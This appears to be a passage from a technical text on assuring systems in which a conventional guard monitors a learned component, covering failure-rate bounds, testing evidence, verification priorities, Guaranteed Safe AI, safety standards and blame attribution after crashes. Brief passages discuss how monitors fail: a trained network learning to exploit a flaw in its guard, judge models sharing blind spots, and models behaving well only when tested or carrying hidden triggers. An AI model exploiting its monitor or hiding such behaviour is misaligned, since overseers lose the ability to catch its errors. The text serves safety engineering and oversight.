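For a guard that monitors another component, M is defined as failures of mechanisms that both use, such as sensors. A requirement that the developers of both misunderstood has the same effect, so it belongs in M too.

Suppose the learned driver fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and shared causes defeat both once in a million hours. Then

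M + F × P = 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

A fleet that drives 3 million hours a year would have about 303 dangerous failures without the guard and at most 3.3 with it. Shared causes account for 3 of the 3.3, and even a perfect guard would not prevent those. Developers could therefore prevent more of the remaining failures by reducing shared causes than by improving the guard.

The failure rate depends on how much the guard and the learned driver share. Suppose the guard takes its list of pedestrians from the driver's perception network, and undetected pedestrians cause a tenth of the driver's dangerous failures. Then M is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and no improvement to the guard's rules can bring the system's failure rate below a tenth of the unguarded driver's.

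An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a failure of this kind. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. That computer gave the right commands but had a fault that kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its output only when both computers had failed. The mistaken health rating therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers suppressed the separate warning to avoid false alarms.

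### False alarms and their costs

The expression for false alarms has the same form:

rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + R × P₂.

M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms, P₂ is the probability that the guard has any flaw that causes false alarms, and R is the rate at which a guard with such a flaw would raise them. F does not appear, because a guard can raise a false alarm while the learned part is working perfectly.

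If a missed failure costs c₁ and a false alarm costs c₂, the expected cost per hour is at most

c₁ × (M + F × P) + c₂ × (M₂ + R × P₂).

Suppose a flawed guard would brake for no reason once every ten hours, so R = 0.1, and take P₂ = 10⁻² and M₂ = 10⁻⁵. The rate of false alarms is then about 10⁻³ per hour. If a missed failure costs $10 million and a false alarm costs $1,000, missed failures cost $11 per hour and false alarms about $1. Without the guard, dangerous failures would cost about $1,010 per hour. But if false alarms sometimes cause rear-end collisions and cost $50,000 on average, they cost about $50 per hour, more than four times as much as missed failures.

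Where false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. It can be higher if tests indicate that R is low, meaning that even a flawed guard would rarely raise a false alarm.

### American Airlines Flight 903

Both expressions assume that the guard's specification matches the real hazard. On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami stalled at 16,000 feet, rolled steeply left and right, and fell more than 3,000 feet. During the upset, the pilots' main displays went blank for two to three seconds. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

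The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the blank screens to a check for unreliable sensor data in the computers that drive the displays (*Safety Recommendation*, 1998). If the roll angle appeared to change by more than 40 degrees per second, the computers reset themselves and ran a self-test. An airliner in normal flight never rolls that fast, so such a reading would usually mean a faulty sensor. This time the aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instruments when they needed them. The pilots regained control, but one passenger was seriously injured. The NTSB recommended changing the software so that it would not reset the displays during an upset.

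The check met its specification, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the reset. Littlewood and Rushby argue that an analyst can't include this kind of error in the probability of imperfection. A rule such as "more than 40 degrees per second means bad data" is right in some situations and wrong in others, so it has a failure rate, like a learned component. Its errors can also cluster in the most dangerous situations, so the problem of hard cases applies here too.

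To account for missed failures, an analyst can estimate s, the share of the learned part's dangerous errors that the specification doesn't cover, and add F × s to M. In the example, an s of 1% adds 10⁻⁶ per hour and nearly doubles the total. A fallback that fails 1% of the times the guard triggers it adds another 10⁻⁶ per hour.

### Estimating the numbers

**The failure rate F** can come from testing. If the true failure probability per test is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs

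n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln α / p.

For 95% confidence this is about 3/p. The table treats each hour as one test.

| Claim | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| Guarded car in the example | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 million |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

If the learned driver fails once during the test, the required test time rises from 30,000 hours to about 47,000. Conditions must also occur as often in the test as they do in real use, and the tester must recognize every failure. According to Littlewood and Rushby, such tests are feasible for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴.

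Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot show that software meets the much lower failure rates life-critical systems need. They add that experiments also can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at those rates, so redundancy doesn't solve the problem.

**Conservative Bayesian inference** reduces the amount of testing by starting from what engineers already know about the design. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 95% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would survive n hours of testing. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another 10n hours without one is

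(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x).

This is at least 96% whatever the value of x. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that without the initial belief, n failure-free hours give only about even odds of surviving another n. Most of the 96% comes from the initial 95%, so the result is only as well supported as that belief.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply the method to self-driving cars, where road testing alone would take too many miles to be feasible. They find that prior knowledge helps most when the design provides strong reasons to expect safety before testing begins. A simple guard with a proof can provide many such reasons, but a neural network provides few.

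Operators can also collect evidence in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) starts with moderate confidence, enough for a limited period of use, and increases it as safe operation accumulates. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10,000 hours of testing support the first 100,000 hours of service, which then support a larger fleet. Early users face a higher estimated risk per hour than later ones.

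**The probability of imperfection P** is a judgement about the guard's design and the evidence for it. Useful evidence includes a short specification taken directly from the safety case, a machine-checked proof, and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that assessors had no experience of estimating such a number. If the guard misses even one failure in testing, it is imperfect, and developers have to replace it and start the assessment again.

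Failure-free tests alone may never make an assessor more confident that a guard is perfect, because a guard with a tiny failure rate would produce the same results. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a probability of failure per demand below some small ε. For example, a reactor protection system might face 100 demands in its lifetime. If ε is 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect system has at least a 99% chance of handling them all, which is practically as good as perfection. Assuming quasi-perfection instead of perfection adds at most ε to the bound on the guarded system's failure probability per demand.

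**The shared-cause rate M** is the hardest value to support with evidence. In the example it accounts for most of the risk, and confirming it by testing would take about 3 million failure-free hours. Engineers instead list everything the two parts have in common, such as sensors, power supplies and requirements, and estimate how often each could make both parts fail. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a common-cause failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand, because some doubt always remains.

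Developers can check part of the estimate by testing the guard on the learned part's failures. If a simulator produces 1,000 such failures and the guard stops them all, developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of failures like these. This test doesn't assume that the guard and the learned part fail independently. But if the simulator gives the guard perfect sensor readings, the test can't reveal a sensor fault that affects both.

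### Limits of the bound for learned parts

The failure rate of a learned part depends on where and when it operates. The taxiing network described earlier failed far more often in the dark than in bright light. If F rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² on winter nights, F × P rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the total in the example becomes 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The bound still holds with the new F if the guard's assumptions hold. On ice, a braking rule that assumes dry asphalt can no longer be considered possibly perfect, so multiplying F by P no longer gives a valid failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby add that hard cases don't seem to become rare as developers work through them, so a long test can still miss many important situations.

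Each update to the model also makes the old test results less relevant. A company that retrains its driving network every month and wants 30,000 new test hours each time needs about 41 cars running day and night. The evidence for P remains valid if the guard and its connections haven't changed.

An attacker can seek out hard cases deliberately. Someone who can reliably make a language model propose a forbidden payment raises its failure probability to 1 for each attempt, so the bound on the probability of a successful attack rises from F × P to P. If the attacker finds a flaw in the guard, every later attempt can succeed.

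Training can have a similar effect without any attacker. If developers reward a network for completing tasks while the guard is active, and a flaw in the guard allows a shortcut that earns reward, the network may learn to use it. The learned part then fails more often because the guard is imperfect, which contradicts the fourth step of the proof. To keep the two factors separate, developers would have to measure F with the guard that the network trained against, and treat any error that gets past it as a shared cause.

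Some guards are certain to make mistakes, such as a language model that judges whether messages are misleading. P is then 1, so adding the guard does not lower the bound. The judge's benefit depends on the share of the first model's errors that it misses. Suppose an agent writes 100 misleading messages a day, and the judge misses 5% of the misleading messages in a standard test set. If the two models have similar blind spots, the judge might miss 40% of the agent's own errors, and customers would receive 40 misleading messages a day instead of 5. Developers can find the judge's miss rate for this agent only by testing it on errors the agent has made, and they have to repeat the test whenever either model changes.

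## Deciding where to spend verification effort

In the base example from the previous section, a guarded car has at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ missed failures per hour. Causes that the learned driver shares with the guard account for 10⁻⁶, and flaws in the guard account for 10⁻⁷. Making the guard ten times less likely to contain a flaw would lower the total by 8%, to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, while a tenfold cut in shared causes would lower it by 82%, to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Developers may be tempted to keep working on the guard because it is the easiest part to prove things about, even when further work would do little to reduce missed failures.

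### Ranking improvements by risk removed

A simple procedure avoids this:

1. List the assumptions on which each guarantee rests. The components' contracts supply most of them.
2. Estimate how much each assumption adds to the rate of missed failures.
3. Estimate what it would cost to reduce that amount.
4. Pay for the improvement that removes the most risk per unit of effort. Then recalculate and repeat.

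Suppose the base example also has the two leaks from the previous section: the specification doesn't cover 1% of the driver's dangerous errors, and the fallback fails 1% of the times the guard triggers it. Each adds 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the total is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The table shows the effect of a tenfold improvement in each item, with invented costs.

| Item to improve tenfold | Risk removed per hour | Cost in engineer-months | Risk removed per month of work |
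|---|---|---|---|
| Shared causes | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gaps in the specification | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fallback | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Guard | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Learned driver | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Improving the driver removes the most risk, because every leak except the shared causes can cause harm only if the driver also makes an error. But the specification and the fallback take less work to improve, and after those improvements, a better driver removes only 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Reducing the shared causes then removes the most risk per month of work. Improving the specification and the fallback and reducing the shared causes takes 55 months of work and lowers the total risk to 4 × 10⁻⁷. Spending 60 months on the driver alone would leave it at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

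The order depends on estimates that may be far off. If shared causes defeat both parts once in 100,000 hours, they belong at the top of the list. Engineers can repeat the calculation with pessimistic values. If the order changes, they should first find out which values are right. Some of this work is useful even though it changes no component. For example, a proof that finds no flaw in the guard lowers the probability of imperfection that an assessor can defend.

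Experience with aircraft suggests that requirements deserve a large share of the effort. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements, and they trace the accidents to the requirements themselves. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. This record suggests that additional work should go into requirements. Manufacturers still couldn't necessarily cut back on verification, since the record may be good because they put so much effort into it.

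### Importance measures

Engineers who analyze larger systems often draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of the faults that can cause an unwanted event. "Or" joins faults that are each enough to cause the event, and "and" joins faults that must occur together. In the base example, a missed failure requires either a shared cause or both a driver failure and a flawed guard.

*Importance measures* rank the faults in such a tree. Four common ones answer different questions:

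- *Birnbaum importance* is how fast the total changes with the probability or rate of one fault. For a flaw in the guard it equals the driver's failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, so improving the guard matters less when the driver is better.
- *Fussell–Vesely importance* is the share of the total that involves the fault. It is 91% for shared causes and 9% for a flawed guard.
- *Risk reduction worth* is the total divided by what it would be if the fault never occurred. It is 11 for shared causes and 1.1 for a flawed guard.
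- *Risk achievement worth* is what the total would be if the fault were certain, divided by the present total. For the guard, this is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ divided by 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 92.

The last two differ greatly for the guard. Making it perfect would hardly help, but losing it would make missed failures 92 times as frequent. The developers should therefore put little effort into improving the guard and enough into keeping it working, for example by checking after every software update that its commands still reach the brakes.

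### Finding what a proof depends on

A fault tree contains only the faults someone put in it. Another method starts from a successful proof and looks for the parts of the design that made the proof succeed. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman build on the idea of *coverage* in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* A specification covers a part of a verified design if changing that part makes the design fail the specification.

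Coverage gives only a yes or a no, so Chockler and colleagues refine it with the degree of responsibility. For each part, let k be the smallest number of other parts that one would have to change, with the specification still satisfied, before it depends on this part alone. The degree is

1 / (1 + k),

or zero if no such set of changes exists.

Suppose a car brakes for an obstacle if its radar, lidar or camera detects it and the brake controller works. The controller has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the car can't brake without it. Each sensor has degree 1/3, because the other two would have to fail before braking depended on it. If the rule requires two of the three sensors to agree, each has degree 1/2. If all three share a power supply, that supply has degree 1.

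A part with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure. A very low degree may indicate needless redundancy, as when any one of a hundred components would be enough. Parts with degree zero are also worth checking, because either they are superfluous or the specification lacks a requirement. For example, if the guard has a rule for traffic from the side but the proof concerns only obstacles straight ahead, the rule contributes nothing to the proof. According to Chockler and colleagues, coverage checks have exposed design errors in industry that earlier verification had missed.

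The method can't reveal that the sensors share a power supply if the model of the design leaves the supply out. It also doesn't account for probabilities, so a controller that almost never fails scores higher than a camera that fails every day. Engineers can use the method to complete their list of assumptions and then rank the list by risk and cost.

### Whether to rely on the learned part

The main dispute in this field is how much effort the learned part itself deserves. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe it as a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". They favour the first, and consider aligning opaque systems with human intentions intractable. They think developers should treat the learned part as an untrusted black box and build the safety argument on conventional components around it.

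Their preferred designs all end in a conventionally engineered backup guard. The most elaborate design has several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. In dense traffic, radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and limit the speed. A separate detector selects the guard for the current conditions. Engineers would have to assure this detector too, but telling a motorway from a traffic jam is much easier than recognizing everything on the road.

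Other engineers want to assure the learned part directly. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) for a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway company SNCF. They consider machine learning one of the most promising ways to automate tasks such as driving, and ask what would have to change before certified systems could use it, even in the most critical roles. Their seven main challenges include estimating a network's failure probability, specifying what it should do and showing that its training data are representative. The paper covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

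Each method of assuring a network supplies part of the evidence. Better training lowers the failure rate but doesn't measure it. Testing and network verification have the limits described earlier. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues found that verification still scales poorly to large models.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, could one day provide the understanding that conventional assurance requires. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had linked learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but considered this some way from sufficient. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) compared four explanation techniques with the obligations that safety standards place on software developers. Some techniques partly helped with specifying requirements or inspecting the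 implementation, but none fully met any of the obligations.

The strongest reason to work on the learned part anyway is that many guards need learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and conclude that both approaches are necessary. They concede that people often can't specify a correct answer in advance for a general-purpose language model, so the checker will probably be another AI system. They want such checkers to differ from the model they check and to be demonstrably more reliable, which is hard when models share so many errors.

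Knowing the required failure rate resolves part of the disagreement. Developers can test a model directly to show that it makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 routine tasks. For self-driving cars, the required rate is much lower. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate of fatal car accidents at slightly more than 10 per billion miles, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 miles per hour, and they expect the public to demand that self-driving cars be 100 or even 1,000 times safer. No test of a network can show a failure rate that low, so developers need a guard or some other argument about the design.

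### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal seeks a guarantee for the whole system, including its effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, require three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen as a result of each of the AI's outputs.
- A *safety specification* states which of these effects are acceptable.
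- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can remain opaque. The braking guard applies this idea on a small scale, using the equations of motion as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to systems that deal with people, economies and medicine. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in powerful AI, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test, and because someone could make it behave badly in response to a hidden trigger that testers have practically no chance of finding.

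"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The paper ranks specifications from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the braking rule, are at level 3. A level 7 specification would include everything people might want in any situation.

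Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier can check each possibility. Second, an AI system that can carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

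The first reply has a price, which one of their own formulas shows. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. With an ε of one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5% chance of a safe hour. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, ε would have to be below 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The second reply shows that accurate prediction is possible, but not that people could audit the model that makes the predictions, and a learned world model would itself be opaque. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that even a model that predicts accurately can lead to unsafe decisions through errors in its memory or in how it evaluates plans. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026)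 proposes learning a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyze. It cites earlier work that measured the error of such abstractions, but the combined system has only been proposed.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps engineers follow to develop critical systems: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the design. It doesn't explicitly include analyzing hazards, validating requirements or making the overall safety case, which they consider the most difficult and error-prone steps. They acknowledge that these may be implicit.

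The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to put the idea into practice, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially led. The programme has changed course twice. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled plans to develop specialized AI for the programme because general models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway, as Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

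*Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis by the new director, Ammann, reports that £18 million has moved to tools for modelling and proof. The original plan also sought international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its immediate goal, verified software and hardware, is much closer to the proof checking described earlier than to a guarantee about an AI's effects on the world.

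The thesis also partly answers Bloomfield and Rushby. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and the programme now funds tools that help people write and audit them.

### How safety standards divide the work

Developers of cars and aircraft can't decide these questions entirely for themselves, because safety standards prescribe how much care each component needs. Most standards use *integrity levels*. Engineers assess how serious a hazard is, and the resulting level determines how rigorously they must design and check the components that prevent it. The general standard IEC 61508 has four levels and links each to a range of failure rates. A rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour falls in the range for level 1, the lowest, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the range for level 2. The standard also sets requirements for the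 development process, so a low failure rate isn't enough to meet a level.

For cars, ISO 26262 defines Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Components that aren't safety-related need only ordinary quality management, or QM. The standard allows *decomposition*, in which two components share a requirement and each can have a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM.

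The last option suits a guarded system. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that the guard takes on the full original level, while the learned part is rated QM, meaning it counts as not safety-related. The two parts must be sufficiently independent, so engineers must look for and remove common causes of failure and causes of cascading failures, in which one part disables the other. For instance, an overloaded driving network could take computing time from the guard. But QM sets no limit on the learned driver's failure rate, and the car's overall rate still depends on it. If the driver failed once an hour, a guard with a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect would still leave a bound of one missed failure in 1,000 hours.

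Splitting a requirement between two learned parts is harder to justify, since such parts tend to fail on the same inputs. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a network with separate branches for camera and lidar data. If one sensor degrades, the other branch should keep the car working. The paper leaves verifying the branches' independence to future work. The branches also feed into one shared network, and a fault there could make both useless.

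ISO 26262 also has a gap in its definition of functional safety, which covers only hazards caused by malfunctions (quoted in Mohan, 2018, *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*). A network that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as designed, so the definition can exclude that hazard. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. In December 2024 ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles and calls for a safety argument about the learned component and its data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before agreeing on a full standard.

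For aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes an arrangement much like the Simplex architecture. The first edition (2017) covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended the practice to aircraft in general. The standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have also been writing ARP6983, a process for certifying the learned component itself. It was still a draft in early 2025. Cars and aircraft are both getting rules for guarding learned components as well as rules for assuring them.

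### Replacing the learned model

Developers may replace a driving network or language model several times a year. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that nobody can trace the effects of retraining to particular parts of a network, so developers have to validate the whole learned component again. The evidence for the rest of the system may still hold, but only if the new model doesn't violate the assumptions behind that evidence.

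| Evidence | What to do when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Proof of the guard | Keep it if the guard's code, inputs and timing are the same. Check that the new model can't bypass the guard or slow it down. |
| Learned part's failure rate | Measure it again, separately for conditions such as night and rain. |
| Shared causes | Check whether the new model uses a sensor, data set or pretrained network that the guard also uses. |
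| Coverage of the specification | Collect the new model's errors and see which ones the guard lets through. |
| Limits on perception errors | Test them again if the guard relies on the model's perception. |
| False alarms | Count them again. A model that drives closer to the limits will trigger the guard more often. |

Zheng and colleagues recommend giving contracts version numbers and updating them when the model, its training data or the conditions of use change. Otherwise a guard may still rely on a guarantee that held only for the old model.

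Suppose the new driver fails ten times as often, once in 1,000 hours. The rate of missed failures rises only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour in the base example, but from 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ with the 1% gaps in the specification and the fallback. Developers therefore have an extra reason to close those gaps first if they want to replace models often.

Missed failures are too rare to reveal such a change quickly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *safety performance indicators*, which track lesser claims in the safety case, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires them. For example, a car might have to stay at least one metre from pedestrians. It will break this rule far more often than it hits anyone, so if violations double in the week after an update, the developers can restore the old model while they investigate.

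## Finding which component caused a failure

When a guarded system fails, at least two things have usually gone wrong: the learned component made an error, and the guard didn't stop it. An investigator can ask how much each error contributed to the outcome, or which component failed to meet its specification. Engineers need both answers, which often differ.

### The counterfactual test

The simplest way to test for a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*.

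The car from the first section is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and has to start braking 35 metres away. The learned driver doesn't brake. The guard should, but two errors delay it. The perception software overstates the distance by 10 metres, and an engineer has entered a braking rate of 10 m/s² instead of 8 in the guard's formula, which lowers the threshold from 35 metres to 30. The guard therefore brakes when the obstacle is only 20 metres away. The table shows what would have happened if some of the errors had been corrected.

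| Errors corrected | True distance when the guard brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | Crash at 56 km/h |
| Threshold | 25 m | Crash at 46 km/h |
| Distance | 30 m | Crash at 32 km/h |
| Distance and threshold | 35 m | No crash |
| Learned driver | The guard doesn't need to brake | No crash |

The learned driver's error passes the but-for test, because the car would not have crashed without it. The guard's two errors, the wrong distance and the low threshold, each fail the test, because the car would still have crashed if only one had been corrected. Under this test, neither error is a cause of the crash, even though the guard would have stopped the car if both had been corrected.

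### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern solve this problem by letting the investigator change other circumstances before applying the test. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference. But if five of the voters had chosen the opponent, each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change before that voter's vote decides the result. Each voter therefore has a degree of 1/6 in an 11–0 victory, and each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1 in a 6–5 victory. The previous section applied this measure to the parts of a verified design.

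In the crash, the learned driver has a degree of responsibility of 1. The wrong distance and the low threshold each have a degree of 1/2, because the crash depends on either one once someone has corrected the other. These degrees measure how close the crash came to depending on each error. They add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total.

The degree also depends on how much detail the investigator includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. A simple model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, and it gives each of them a degree of 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0 and Suzy 1. (Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2 if the investigator refuses to consider a case in which Billy's accurate throw misses.)

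The same thing can happen inside a guard. If the perception software had missed the obstacle, the guard would have had no distance to compare with its threshold. In a detailed model, the low threshold would then have had a degree of 0 for this crash. The engineers would still need to correct the threshold, because it could cause the next crash.

The cause of a failure is harder to identify when components react to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard put an antidote in it. Standard definitions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, although without it there would have been no poison. A learned driver that takes more risks when its guard is switched on raises a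 similar problem. The paper proposes a definition that accounts for how each agent's choices depend on what it has observed. In simulations of a card game, correcting for such cases changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method.

### Blame and what people knew

The degree of responsibility takes no account of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the *degree of blame* for an action as its expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed before acting:

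blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation).

In one example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Software has no beliefs in the relevant sense, so in the crash the question concerns people such as the engineer who entered the braking rate. If she sincerely believed that the brakes achieve 10 m/s², she saw no way for her entry to cause a crash, and her degree of blame is 0. But suppose the brake supplier's data sheet gave the rate as 8 m/s². An engineer who had read it would have known that the threshold was too low. Suppose she would also have expected the learned driver to miss an obstacle sooner or later, with an 80% chance that the distance reading would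 be right at that moment and a 20% chance that it would be wrong. Her degree of blame would then be

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9.

This is higher than the threshold's actual degree of responsibility, because she could not have counted on a second error to share it.

Whether to use 0 or 0.9 depends on whether she should have read the data sheet. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its documented side effects. They add that legal theories differ on whether to use what a person knew, should have known, or believes after the event. Their definition leaves out a person's intentions and alternatives, so it doesn't settle moral guilt.

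### Shapley shares

If several teams have to divide the cost of a failure, they need shares that add up to 1. They can calculate these with the *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory. They consider adding the errors to a faultless system one at a time, in every possible order. Each error's share is the fraction of orders in which adding it first causes the crash.

| Order | Error that makes the crash happen |
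|---|---|
| Driver, distance, threshold | Distance |
| Driver, threshold, distance | Threshold |
| Distance, driver, threshold | Driver |
| Distance, threshold, driver | Driver |
| Threshold, driver, distance | Driver |
| Threshold, distance, driver | Driver |

The driver's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and the other two errors have 1/6 each. For n errors the general formula is

share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

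where the sum runs over all sets S of the other errors, |S| is the number of errors in S, and v(S) is the harm that S alone would cause. In the table, v is 1 for a crash and 0 for no crash.

The harm v can also be a quantity, such as impact speed. The 56 km/h then divides into about 32 for the driver, 15 for the wrong distance and 9 for the low threshold. The distance error now has a larger share than the threshold error because, on its own, it reduces the guard's effectiveness more.

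*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several such methods. The Shapley value is the only one that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total harm, agents who contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on its own contributions and never falls when they rise. The Banzhaf index, a related method, gives equal weight to every set of other errors instead of every order. It can assign more blame than the total harm, as it does in this crash.

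| Measure | Driver | Distance | Threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

Shapley shares depend on where the investigator draws the boundaries between components, which is a weakness in a dispute. If one company supplies both the perception software and the guard, and the investigator counts them as a single component, the driver's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the combined component has the other 1/2, even though what happened is the same.

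The other weakness is that a component's share of the shortfall can rise when it improves the system. Suppose a car earns 10 points if its driver goes fast with a good guard, 0 if the driver goes fast with a bad guard, and 1 if the driver goes slowly with either. The present guard is bad. If the driver goes fast, the system falls 10 points short of the best result, and the driver's share is 0.5. If the developers make the driver slow down, the shortfall drops to 9 points, but the driver's share rises to 4.5. A team that wanted to keep the driver's share low would leave it going fast. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method without this flaw, but it leaves some of the harm unassigned.

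### Checking the contracts

All these measures rank the learned driver first, but the car's contracts give a different result. The designers treated the driver as untrusted, so the contracts contain no guarantee about its behaviour that it could have breached. The contract for the perception software guaranteed a distance within a metre of the true value, and the software was wrong by 10 metres. This breached the contract if the weather and light were within the conditions it covers.

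The guard was required to brake in time only if it received the correct distance. It received the wrong distance, so the requirement did not strictly apply. To check whether the guard was also faulty, the investigator has to rerun it with the correct distance. It then brakes at 30 metres instead of the required 35, so it would have failed even with a perfect sensor. Perception and the guard therefore both breached their requirements.

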